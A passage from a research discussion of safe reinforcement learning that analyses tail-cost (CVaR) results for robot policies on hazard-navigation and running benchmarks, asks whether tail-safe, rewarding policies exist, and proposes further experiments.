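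This explanation is nearly circular. A policy with a CVaR at 0.1 of at most 25 already keeps more than 90% of its episodes within budget, so if its average return is also high, safe and rewarding episodes must be common. The idea would explain more if the frequency of such episodes in an ordinary policy predicted whether a stricter constraint would later succeed.

In a limited test, Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one seed per setting and the same λ throughout.

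| Hazards | Average return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, safe episodes became less common and the tail grew, as the explanation predicts. But even with one hazard, when 90% of episodes were safe and earned a high return, CVaR was above 25. No setting kept the tail within the budget, so the runs do not show a point at which controlling it becomes possible.

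With the usual eight hazards, safe episodes earned slightly more reward than the average episode, so safety and reward did not conflict in every layout. The policy achieved both in about a third of the layouts.

The run with two hazards earned a return of −0.4, while the run with four earned 27.3. This gap is hard to explain by task difficulty, because removing hazards cannot make the best policy worse. The same route earns the same reward and incurs no more cost. Training evidently failed in the run with two hazards, and since each setting used only one seed, a similar failure could explain the low return with 16.

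The hazard runs also used a fairly low penalty on cost. At λ = 0.06, the penalty for one unsafe step cancelled the average reward from about two steps in the eight-hazard run, compared with about nine steps on HalfCheetah, where λ was 25. The hazard runs tested only one penalty, so they don't show how safe the robot could have become with a higher one.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge a further problem with the main comparison. The tasks on which some method controlled the tail were all running tasks, and those on which no method did were all navigation tasks. The two groups differ in many ways besides how common safe and rewarding episodes are. For example, a running robot can comply with its speed limit by slowing down slightly, while a navigating robot has to sense hazards in new positions and steer around them.

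SteinGate kept about 99% of episodes within budget on the circle tasks and gave up little reward, which suggests that navigation itself is not the obstacle. These results measure how often violations occur rather than CVaR, but they weaken the case for a simple division between running and navigation tasks.

### Does a good safe policy exist?

The failures among dense hazards have two possible explanations. Perhaps no policy can keep the worst tenth of episodes within budget and still earn a high return. Hazards may block the useful routes in some layouts, or the robot's sensors may not detect enough for it to avoid them. Alternatively, such policies may exist but current methods do not find them.

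*FAITH* (2026) defines a related idea for single states, calling a state feasible if some policy can avoid unsafe states from there indefinitely. The requirement here is less strict about safety, since it allows cost up to a budget, but it also includes reward.

Some evidence shows that a policy can have a safe tail and still earn a positive return. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an algorithm called SafeDreamer earned a return of 6.6 on CarGoal1 with a mean cost of 0. If that mean is exact, there were no costly episodes. The paper describes the policy as too cautious, because the cost limit was 40.

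Training also sometimes fails to find good policies that are achievable. Sootla and colleagues found that some runs of a PID Lagrangian method on PointPush1 reached a return of 15, while others settled at about 5. They concluded that training was finding local maxima, policies that no small change can improve. On the Safety-Gymnasium version of the task, none of the three algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming compared averaged more than 0.6.

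None of this shows that a tail-safe policy could match the return of about 25 that standard methods earn on PointGoal1 while exceeding the budget. In the SteinGate comparison, methods with more compliant episodes generally earned less, as they would if safety and reward really conflicted. The existing results give only a lower bound on how much a tail-safe policy can earn.

A planner with complete knowledge of each test layout could search for the most rewarding route with a cost of at most 25, giving an upper bound on the reward possible within the budget. If even these routes earned little reward in many layouts, better training could not help much. If they earned a reward close to 25 in nearly all layouts, the obstacle would have to be the robot's limited sensing or the training method. Training a policy with the true hazard positions as inputs would help separate these two causes.

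Researchers could also test this without training new policies. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated every policy on a task with the same 100 random seeds, so the policies faced the same starting layouts. Researchers could check, for each layout, whether at least one policy completed a safe and rewarding episode. If different policies succeeded in different layouts, and nearly every layout had at least one success, blocked routes could not explain the failures. If all the policies failed in the same layouts, that would point to a limit in the task, though the policies might also share a weakness.

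Isolating the effect of task type would take new experiments. Researchers could give the navigating robot a speed limit instead of hazards, or place hazards in the path of a running robot. Running each version with several seeds and a range of penalties would show whether the hazards, the robot or the training makes the tail hard to control.
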